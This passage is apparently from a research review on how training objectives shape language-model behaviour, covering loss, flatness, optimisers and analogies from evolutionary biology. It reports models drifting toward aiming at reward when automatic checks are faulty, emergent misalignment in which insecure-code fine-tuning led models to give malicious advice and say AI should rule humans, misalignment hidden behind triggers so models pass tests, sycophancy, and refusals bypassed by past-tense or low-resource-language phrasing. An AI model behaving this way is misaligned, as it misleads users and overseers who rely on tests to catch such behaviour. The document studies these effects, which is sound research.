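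The reward–penalty formula gives a rough idea of why. It applies to answers, and gradient descent doesn't choose from a list of motives, but suppose for illustration that it did, and that aiming to follow instructions starts with 80 per cent of the influence and aiming at reward with 20 per cent. If both always earn the same reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the same for both and cancels out, so the split stays at 80 to 20 however long training lasts.

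Small differences in reward can still have large effects. If the automatic check is faulty on one task in a hundred, and aiming at reward earns one extra point on that task, the average advantage of aiming at reward is 0.01. With $\beta=0.002$, that advantage multiplies the odds of aiming at reward by 148, and its share rises from 20 to 97 per cent, the same change as in the flattery example. So anyone predicting motives from a reward would want to examine the rare cases in which the motives lead to different rewards. If there are no such cases, the prediction has to be based on earlier training and on how networks tend to generalise.

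One objection to a fixed list of motives is that a network might instead learn many habits that no short description of its aims would capture. The patchwork in the behavioral selection model allows for this but makes the model harder to test, because some patchwork will fit almost any behaviour. The model's predictions become more definite only with an independent account of which motives are likely at the start.

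### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in situations that the training data never covered. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples were all coding tasks, but the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over humans when asked about unrelated subjects. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original almost never did. The rate varied considerably between models.

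The training loss covered only the code, so the objective neither required nor ruled out these other answers. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would have had the same loss on the training examples.

In one control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security. Fine-tuning on these examples did not produce the broad change, which suggests that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the kind of assistant that would write them. Most text in which someone secretly supplies dangerous code presumably involves bad intentions. If pretraining has linked such conduct with other malicious behaviour, the easiest way for fine-tuning to make the code more likely may be to make a malicious character in general more likely.

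Researchers at OpenAI later found evidence for this kind of explanation inside a model. They identified internal features that corresponded to different characters, or *personas*, and could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour by adjusting a feature associated with a toxic persona. Repairing the behaviour may be harder than it looks, because common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers", as the title of a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues puts it. A model may therefore pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training.

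Emergent misalignment was a surprise, and the persona explanation came afterwards. But the explanation does suggest that changing the apparent reason for a bad action should change how far the effects spread, even if the action stays the same. The result with the security class supports this prediction, but no one can use it to calculate the 20 per cent.

### Predicting motives from the history of training

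*Developmental cognitive interpretability* is a research agenda for making such predictions before training. Its supporters want to describe a model by a few hidden quantities, such as how much it values different goals, and to work out how each stage of training changes them. The agenda assumes that behaviour in new situations has enough structure for a few understandable quantities to capture it, that researchers can predict those quantities from the training process alone, and that rules learned from some training processes will apply to others.

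The first test used simple agents in mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained neural networks to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red diamond. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Their first analysis covered 108 agents that had only trained with one object in the maze, so their reward had never depended on choosing between two.

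These agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores. Agents tended to follow the shape of their training object more than its colour. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded those goals.

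To predict these choices from an agent's training, Brown and Young simulated how the value of each colour and shape would change. In the simplest version, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises both equally until the rewarded object reaches a fixed total. Take a total of 4, and train an agent first on red diamonds and then on red crosses:

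| Stage | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red diamonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After red crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross already has a value of 2 because it is red, so the agent learns less about crosses. It gives crosses a value of 1, whereas an agent trained only on red crosses would give them a value of 2. The two-stage agent should choose a black diamond over a black cross about 73 per cent of the time. Its most recent training rewarded crosses, so someone who looked only at that reward would predict the opposite.

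The full method allows that some features may be easier to learn than others, and that training on one may affect another. With 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the simpler alternatives Brown and Young tried. Some of these agents had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two.

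The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests. A version of the method that ignored order did almost as well, so either the effects of order are small or the method doesn't yet describe them properly. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent.

The 57 numbers came from the observed choices of trained agents and couldn't have been derived from the reward. An agent that reaches a red diamond earns the same reward whether it follows the colour or the shape, so the reward can't explain why shape had the stronger influence. Brown and Young attribute that to the type of network. Even in the maze, then, predicting what an agent would pursue required measurements of how similar agents generalise. Nobody has yet shown directly that the same approach can predict large language models' motives from training alone,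 and possible motives are much harder to list than colours and shapes.

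## Why do models with the same objective or the same loss behave differently?

A training objective scores a network's outputs on the training data, and many different networks can get the same score. Two such networks may make different errors, so that one is better at adding and the other at translating. They may also give the same probabilities on all the training text but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Which network training produces then depends on the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and chance.

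Researchers disagree about how much language models with the same loss can differ. Some have produced models with the same loss and clearly different abilities, while others have found that such models are almost interchangeable as long as they were trained on the same text.

### Underspecification

This problem is usually called *underspecification*, a name that comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but the model doesn't train on them.

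D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones.

A held-out test is a poor way to find such differences because it contains the same coincidences as the training data. The maze agents in the previous section could reach a red diamond by following either its colour or its shape, and both strategies would score perfectly on a test with more red diamonds. Web text is far more varied than mazes or labelled photographs, so it may contain fewer of these coincidences.

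### Equal loss and unequal accuracy

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for language models with the same loss but different abilities. They used artificial text because nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach on real text. They generated one corpus from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model, and one from an existing language model, OPT, which they restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They knew the true probabilities behind each corpus, so they could calculate the minimum loss (3.196 nats for the grammar) and train networks until their loss was close to it.

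The networks had between 2 million and 730 million parameters and learned to fill in a missing token. Liu and colleagues then tested them on *downstream* tasks, which are what people want a model to do after pretraining. For the grammar, the task was to identify hidden symbols in a sentence's structure. For the OPT text, they used standard tests such as QNLI, in which the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

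Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on downstream tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The researchers then added a second objective, designed to harm downstream performance without raising the pretraining loss. These networks did worse than normally trained ones.

A large network can imitate a small one exactly, for instance by setting its extra parameters to zero. That copy would have the small network's loss and its weaker downstream performance. Training could have found this solution but didn't, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of an inductive bias towards networks that transfer better.

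"Almost the same loss" leaves some room for doubt because, by the loss-budget argument, a difference too small to notice in the average can hide a whole rare ability. One of their comparisons avoids this problem. They imagined a network whose internal representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities, so its excess loss is exactly zero. A linear formula fitted to those probabilities did worse on the downstream tasks than one fitted to the internal states of real networks. So even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a network holds information in a form that is easy to use.

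The implications for large models are less clear, because the differences were most prominent near the loss floor, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching it on real, large-scale data is currently too expensive.

### The flatness hypothesis

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how *flat* each solution is, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Suppose a network is at a minimum of the loss, and we shift every parameter by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The loss then rises on average by about

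$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature along each parameter. Take two solutions with the same loss, one with a trace of 100 and the other with a trace of 400. Shifts with a variance of 0.0001 would raise the loss by 0.005 nats at the first and 0.02 nats at the second.

Training produces these shifts because each step uses a small random batch of text. They continue even at a perfect solution, since text is unpredictable and each batch pushes the model towards the words that happened to occur in it. Liu and colleagues prove that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, therefore drifts towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. In their experiments, flatter networks with the same loss also tended to do better on downstream tasks.

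The proof explains why training finds flat solutions, but not why flat solutions should help with new tasks. Liu and colleagues prove the link between flatness and new tasks only for a simplified artificial language, and expect a more general proof to need new mathematical tools.

Networks that behave identically can differ in flatness. One example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and give the same output for every input. But the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Flatness can therefore predict behaviour only if training tends to produce flat solutions that also have some other useful feature.

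*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested the hypothesis on larger models, using 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training runs used data from four customers of the company Baseten, with different learning rates (the size of each training step) and batch sizes. Some runs adjusted all the parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. GPT-5.5 graded the results on each customer's task.

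Within each combination of model and method, versions with a lower loss tended to get better grades, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. Flatness added no reliable information. It correlated more weakly with the grades in every combination, and in one combination the flatter versions did worse.

As O'Neill and colleagues point out, this result doesn't refute the original hypothesis. The customers' tests measured the task the model had just trained on, whereas Liu and colleagues' claim was about transfer to other tasks at the same loss. When O'Neill and colleagues compared only pairs whose losses were within 0.01 nats, the flatter version got the better grade in 57 to 77 per cent of pairs, depending on the group.

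They also checked how well the models still followed general instructions after fine-tuning. Among eight models, two for each dataset, flatter ones did better, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between the trace and the score, compared with −0.36 for loss. But with only eight models, the correlation for the trace falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two models in each pair were also trained with different optimisers, AdamW and Muon, so something else about the optimiser might explain the difference. Flatness may well be related to how much general ability a model keeps, but the evidence is still weak.

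### A different optimiser at the same loss

A pretraining corpus mixes sources such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, looked at another geometric property, the distance between the parameter settings that minimise these losses. They expected a model to do better on new tasks if these settings were close together.

To see why, suppose that the loss on each task is a simple quadratic, $\frac{a}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert^2+c$, and that training on $K$ sources puts the parameters $\theta$ at the average of their minima $\theta_k$. If a new task is a random draw from the same distribution as the sources, its expected loss is

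$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{train}}+\frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the minima are spread. Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore differ on new tasks, and the one with the smaller spread does better. The extra term shrinks as the number of sources grows, though, and Chen and colleagues note that real corpora can have more than 50. In this simple model, the effect would then be small unless the minima are far apart.

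The Nexus optimiser favours close minima indirectly. Ordinary training computes the gradients for several batches at the same parameter values and adds them up. Nexus makes a copy of the model and takes a small step on it after each batch, so that every gradient after the first is computed where the previous step ended. It then passes the copy's total movement to an ordinary optimiser as if it were the gradient. This favours parameters at which different batches have similar gradients, so that learning from one source also helps with others.

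Chen and colleagues compared Nexus with plain AdamW on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They kept the data, architecture and shared settings the same, and tested the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For the largest model, they also repeated the comparison with twice as much training text and with a different schedule for the learning rate. Each cell gives the result for AdamW and then for Nexus:

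| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Average loss on benchmark answers | Average accuracy | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.606, 1.602 | 1.633, 1.601 | 37.1%, 40.3% | 44%, 59% | 36.6%, 36.6% |
| Twice the text | 1.591, 1.588 | 1.623, 1.593 | 38.0%, 41.7% | 54%, 62% | 35.2%, 44.1% |
| Other schedule | 1.526, 1.528 | 1.572, 1.541 | 41.0%, 43.4% | 60%, 59% | 41.5%, 34.8% |

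The average score on the eight benchmarks improved every time, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. In the main comparison, more than half of the gain came from GSM8K, and the other seven benchmarks improved by only about 1.5 points on average.

The gains on single benchmarks were much less stable. The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared under the other schedule, and BBH showed no change in one comparison, a 9-point gain in another and a 7-point drop in the third. But the average loss on the benchmark answers fell by about 0.03 in all three. So Nexus seems to have a real but small effect on how well a model predicts answers, and much less predictable effects on its score on any one benchmark.

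The amount of loss still mattered. Changing the schedule lowered the pretraining loss of plain AdamW by 0.08 and raised its average accuracy by 3.9 points, a larger gain than Nexus produced in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues also found that Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but that the two optimisers have almost the same downstream loss at a given pretraining loss.

### One curve for each corpus

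The most extensive evidence that loss settles downstream performance comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected over 6,000 saved copies of models and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on downstream tests. For models trained on the same corpus, the points lay close to a single curve of the form

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}},$$

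where $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach, and researchers fit $K$ and $\kappa$ to the data. Researchers call such a relation a *loss-to-loss scaling law*.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and retrained. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, the change had at most affected how far along the curve they got. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or schedule did not move the curve. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, or replacing a transformer (Llama) with a different architecture (Mamba) moved it slightly. Changing the training corpus moved it a lot.

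Their closest comparison used Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. All the figures are losses, and those for the tests measure how well a model predicted the correct answer:

| Training corpus | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
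| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture on a fixed corpus altered the average test loss by between 0.02 and 0.16, whereas changing the corpus for a fixed architecture altered it by up to 0.87.

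The averages also hide differences between corpora. The Mamba models trained on The Pile and on C4 had nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text and nearly the same average test loss. But the one trained on The Pile was better on MMLU, by 0.53, and worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 0.29. Both were trained on the same objective, but they were good at different things because their training text differed.

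O'Neill and colleagues saw a related pattern in models from different developers, before any fine-tuning. On some customer tasks, Llama models predicted the text better than Qwen models of a similar size, but got lower grades for the answers they wrote. Anyone comparing models by loss should therefore check that the models were trained on the same data.

Some later work supports the idea of a single curve. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of one corpus. They used each document once for some models, repeatedly for others, and along with paraphrases for the rest. In all three cases, a model's loss on held-out text predicted its average accuracy on five benchmarks and its average loss on the answers to harder ones. Paraphrasing changes the training data but presumably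 not their subject matter, so this result fits the earlier one.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this relation the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They rely on it to argue that researchers can compare designs by pretraining loss in small experiments. But they explicitly assume the correspondence, so their results are not further evidence for it.

### How far the findings conflict

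The size of the effects explains much of the conflict. The average test loss of the Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu differed by 0.16, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues count as a limited effect of architecture. This difference is five times the average gain from Nexus. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and model sizes, but a gain as small as Nexus's would be hard to see on a graph that covers models from early training to the end. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also studied only standard methods, and they say a new optimisation strategy might shift the curve.

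Loss and accuracy also measure different things. When Chen and colleagues changed the schedule, Nexus lowered the loss on GSM8K answers by 0.043, more than in the main comparison, but accuracy fell by a point. A model can give the correct answer more probability without making it the most probable one, and the debate about emergent abilities showed that exact scoring can turn small differences into large ones. Accuracy can therefore differ greatly even when two losses are smoothly related. For example, one Mamba model never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss on the answers still followed the curve.

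Average scores also vary less than scores on single tests. Suppose a model's score on each of 25 tests differs from its expected value by about 5 points, independently of the others. The average then differs from its expected value by only about 5/√25, or 1 point. Two models can therefore match closely on average and still differ by several points on most of the tests.

This helps explain a finding that seems to undermine the idea of predicting abilities from loss. Lourie and colleagues report that an earlier study, by Lourie and others in 2025, found that as few as 39 per cent of downstream tasks scaled reliably. On the rest, performance might get worse, get worse before it got better, or stay flat and then jump.

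However, models with the same loss can perform equally well even when performance doesn't scale reliably. Suppose accuracy on a task falls and then rises as the loss goes down. If all models trained on one corpus follow this path, two models with the same loss will have the same accuracy, even though nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. The 39 per cent figure is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, but it isn't evidence against the correspondence between loss and performance.

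In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained networks with up to about 200 million parameters to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules. They then tested how well the networks could predict 36 properties of molecules. Larger networks generally did better, but longer training often didn't help. They saved 17 copies of one network with 4.87 million parameters over four passes through the data. The pretraining loss kept falling, but when they fitted a linear formula to the network's internal states to predict each property, a lower loss went with worse predictions for 26 of the 36 properties.

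The network's internal states became less useful for predicting the properties of the test molecules even as it got steadily better at filling in missing symbols in them, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain the decline. Fine-tuning the whole network hid much of the problem, because performance then levelled off early instead of getting worse. Measures of flatness did not reliably predict the results either. The result on 26 out of 36 tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, since 24 of the tasks came from quantum chemistry and may well rise and fall together. Still, the study shows that a close link between loss and ability in English text may not carry over to other kinds of data.

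### Objective, data, inductive bias and chance

To measure what one of these factors contributes, a researcher has to vary it and keep the others fixed. The evidence is best for data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the loss formula and the architecture the same and changed the corpus, which shifted the relation between loss and test performance more than any other change did.

The evidence for inductive bias comes from training models on the same data with different architectures or optimisers. These changes mostly had small effects on average test loss, but sometimes had large effects on single tests. Llama and Mamba had the same loss on the training corpus but differed by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions.

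Chance is harder to rule out, because a difference between two optimisers on one benchmark could be due to the random seeds alone, as in the earlier experiments on emergence. Researchers need several runs with each optimiser to tell whether the optimiser or the seed made the difference. But even in their small-scale study, Liu and colleagues left out error bars for the OPT text because producing them would have taken too much compute.

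We learn least from these experiments about the objective itself, because none of them replaced next-token prediction with another general-purpose loss on the same text. It is also not always clear where the objective ends and inductive bias begins. Chen and colleagues describe Nexus as changing the optimiser's bias, but they also show that it approximately minimises

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{K-1}{4K}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla L_i(\theta),\nabla L_j(\theta)\big),$$

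where $\gamma$ is the size of the small steps and the cosine measures how well the gradients of two sources agree. If the objective is whatever quantity training pushes down, Nexus has a different objective from AdamW, and only the cross-entropy part is the same. Its results then show that equal cross-entropy allows different behaviour, but not that equal objectives do.

The effect of each factor depends on the others, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the difference in behaviour to each one. Chen and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 10, 40 and 70 per cent mathematics. As the share of mathematics rose, the advantage of the Nexus optimiser on mathematical tests shrank, while its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. The choice of optimiser mattered most for the subjects with the least training text.

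## What does an explanation from the objective leave unexplained?

Training can produce different networks with the same loss, so a trained network has some features that its objective did not require. Biologists face a similar problem with natural selection. A trait may be useful to an animal now even though it arose for another reason, and some traits were never useful.

### By-products in biology

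Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists who divide an organism into separate traits and explain each one as the best design for some purpose. The title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Putting a dome on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangles between them, called spandrels. The artists at St Mark's made use of the four spandrels under this dome by filling each with a mosaic of an evangelist. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the builders had designed the spandrels to hold them.

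Gould and Lewontin argue that many biological traits are like this. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but that use doesn't explain why they became so small. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Chance also matters. A new mutation with an advantage of $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through the population, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100.

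They objected most strongly to explanations that no result could overturn. In one experiment, the biologist Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the dummy and their mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males may have recognised the dummy after the first time. Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

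When other researchers repeated the work with a related species, the males were never aggressive towards their mates after seeing the dummy. The researchers suggested that females might be scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. With that explanation, both results were consistent with evolutionary theory, but any other result would have been too.

Developers wrote the loss down, so people who explain a model's behaviour by its objective can't invent a new purpose for training. But once they have seen a behaviour, they can usually find text in the corpus that would account for it.

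The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes several claims that philosophers and biologists separated in response to the criticism. One is that natural selection is enough to explain most traits. Another is that explaining the apparent design of organisms is biology's central task. A third is that looking for adaptations first is the most efficient way to study a trait, even if selection turns out to have had little to do with it. Similarly, a researcher can start from a model's objective without believing that it explains most of what the model does.

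The entry also describes a stricter test, by Orzack and Sober. To show that a trait is optimal, a model that assumes only natural selection must predict the trait's measured value, and do so about equally well for different individuals in the population. Most derivations from training objectives have not passed a test like this. McCoy and colleagues, for example, predicted that language models would be more accurate on common answers, but not how much more accurate. Testing whether a prediction holds equally well across individuals would mean training several networks with different random seeds.

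### Leftovers from training

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) applies this criticism to neural networks. Researchers often examine only the finished network, find a pattern that makes sense to them, and assume that the network relies on it. Saphra compares their explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. The pattern may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that doesn't influence the output.

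Her example in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, is neurons in image-classifying networks that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though the neurons seem obviously necessary for recognising cats. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the neurons were a remnant of early training.

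It would be wrong to explain the neurons by saying that they lower the finished network's loss, though they may have lowered the loss when they formed. Each training step follows the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters, so it can add something that helps the network at that point but hinders it once the network has improved.

A behaviour can also be a by-product of training. The malicious advice given by the models fine-tuned on insecure code is a likely example, since their fine-tuning loss covered only the code. Unlike palaeontologists, AI researchers can repeat the training with the suspected cause removed. Saphra says that causal claims require such interventions, and that watching a network develop is not always enough. She also says that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property of the input, can be made without studying the network's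 training history.

### "It was trained to predict the next token"

The objective doesn't explain by-products. The opposite worry is that it can seem to explain everything. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that a language model lacks some mental ability because its training already accounts for what it does. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the reader has to say where the absent character will look for it. If a model answers correctly, a sceptic may say that it was only trained to predict the next token.

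Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation fits both a model that matches surface patterns from similar stories and one that has a general ability to work out what people believe. To tell them apart, we could change the details of the story and see whether the model still succeeds. Suppose the pattern-matching model would pass such a test 20 per cent of the time, and the other 90 per cent. A pass would multiply the odds in favour of the general ability by 4.5. But "it was trained to predict the next token" gives no probability of a pass, so the result can't count for or against that explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the explanation to explaining all human behaviour by matter in motion, which is true but predicts nothing.

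They also point out that an explanation by training and an explanation by ability can both be correct. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a model could predict the next token by adding.

The charge is fair against the slogan, but a derivation can yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862, Darwin examined a Madagascan orchid whose nectar was in a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth must exist with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin couldn't have predicted this from the theory of natural selection alone, because he also needed the length of the spur and the assumption that some insect pollinated the flower.

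The prediction about common answers has the same structure. It follows from the cross-entropy loss, the frequencies in the training text and the assumption that the model's evidence is imperfect. Changing the objective would change this prediction. If developers weighted the training text so that every candidate answer counted equally, the argument would predict no preference for the common ones. This answers a critic who could object that the prediction comes entirely from the other two premises. Grzankowski and colleagues make a point similar to the critic's about the Sally-Anne task, where they credit the prediction that models will fail on altered versions to the pattern-matching hypothesis and not to the facts about training.

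Even if we can correctly predict from the training objective which answers will be hard for a model, we may not learn whether it has a general ability. A model that had learned a general method for deciphering messages, but applied it unreliably, could favour common answers just as a pattern matcher would. We need other tests to tell the two apart.

### What the objective leaves open about a degree

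An objective often fixes the direction of a graded property but not its size, partly because the size depends on how far the model is from the optimum. Suppose many sentences in the training text begin "The engineer said that", and the next word is "she" in 30 per cent of them and "he" in the rest. A perfect predictor gives "she" a probability of 30 per cent. A model with an excess loss of 0.028 nats on this word could give "she" a probability of either 20 or 41 per cent. With an excess this small, the model must favour "he", but the strength of that bias can vary.

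Biderman and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem, in which a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match employment statistics. They cite studies that found that matching the share of women in the training images isn't enough, and they know of no training method that achieves the goal.

One could defend the derivation by claiming each model is the best possible for its size and data. Gould and Lewontin criticised a similar argument in biology, where people explained a flaw in one part of an animal as contributing to the best overall design. The defence is informative only if someone works out in advance what the best model of that size would do.

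The two models in the "engineer" example also have the same excess loss, so their distance from the optimum can't explain why one gives "she" a probability of 20 per cent and the other 41 per cent. Gould and Lewontin describe a similar case in *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. On rocky, windy coasts, its shells are almost always white, thick and squat. The shells can become white in two ways, thick in two ways and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Natural selection can explain why the shells are white, thick and squat, but not why snails on one island have a different combination from those on another.

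Saphra and her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. In copies saved during training, some classifiers moved to a better cluster, but others became more firmly fixed in the one they were in, so unfinished training could not explain all the differences. To explain how a particular classifier generalised, the researchers had to know the path it had taken during training.

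The size of an effect can also depend on the scale of measurement. On the cipher task, the gap in accuracy between common and rare answers was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1. But GPT-4 was 3.9 times as accurate on common answers as on rare ones, while o1 was only 2.0 times as accurate. So o1 is more sensitive than GPT-4 to how common an answer is when measured by the difference in accuracy, but less sensitive when measured by the ratio. Cross-entropy uses logarithms of probabilities, but someone who wants a message deciphered has no reason to prefer that scale.

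Several training stages can affect the same trait. Suppose supervised fine-tuning triples the odds that a model flatters its users, and preference training then divides those odds by three. The finished model flatters as often as the pretrained one did, so someone who compared only those two models might conclude that neither stage had an effect. Biderman and colleagues note that each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias that came from the data.

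Developers can even change a trait without any training. According to Biderman and colleagues, when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but no one could have predicted this from the model's training objective.

### How far these limits apply to capabilities

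Distance from the optimum matters less for a discrete capability once a model is good enough. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of sums right and one that gets 99.99 per cent right can both add by most standards, and few people need to know why a model has one score rather than the other. It is hard to tell whether a model has reached this level, though, because the average loss is a poor measure of a rare ability.

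When some training runs produce a network with an ability and others don't, we still need to explain why each run turned out as it did. This may be easier because there are only a few outcomes to explain. The abstract of Saphra's 2025 talk, *And Nothing Between*, suggests that language models may naturally learn discrete concepts, and that researchers can identify these from the course of training and from random differences between runs. If so, researchers could sometimes explain a network's behaviour by identifying which of two rules it had learned, without accounting for every percentage point of its score.

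Measurement affects capabilities at least as much as graded properties, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed.

Later training stages can hide a capability without removing it. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to refuse harmful requests complied when people phrased the requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data. On Harding and Sharadin's account, these models still had the capability, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough. By contrast, a model that flatters people in ordinary conversations is sycophantic there even if some unusual prompt would stop it, so to explain its sycophancy we have to explain the combined effect of all the training stages.

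### Studying how behaviour forms

Biderman and colleagues think researchers should fill these gaps by studying training itself. Their position paper, which Saphra co-wrote, criticises an attitude they call "fix it in post", after film-makers who leave problems for the editing stage. When a model behaves badly, developers usually train it further to suppress the behaviour and spend little effort finding out why it arose.

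They want a theory of training that would let people do three things, each harder than the one before: *predict* a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before training begins; *intervene* during training if the property is developing badly; and *design* a training procedure that reliably produces the desired properties.

Researchers have had the most success predicting pretraining loss, but they have also made progress on predicting memorisation, in which a model learns to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. The Pythia paper predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text from late in training. Its experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Other work found that a partly trained copy of a model predicted what the finished model would memorise better than a smaller, fully trained model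 did. Still, nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise before training it.

The paper's examples of intervention are mostly tests of cause and effect. In one, language models suddenly developed an internal structure that reflected syntax, and soon afterwards they became much better at grammar. Researchers changed when the structure formed and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Using the same approach to correct a harmful trait during training would be a further step. Biderman and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers could change the data mixture when they see a bias emerging. Producing a specified trait by design is even further off, as the image generator example shows.

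Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that prediction, intervention and design are not enough for understanding. A developer could predict a model's sycophancy by extending a curve fitted to earlier models, or avoid it by trying thousands of training recipes, without knowing why either method worked. A developer could likewise use Gao and colleagues' curves to predict over-optimisation without knowing why the curves fit.

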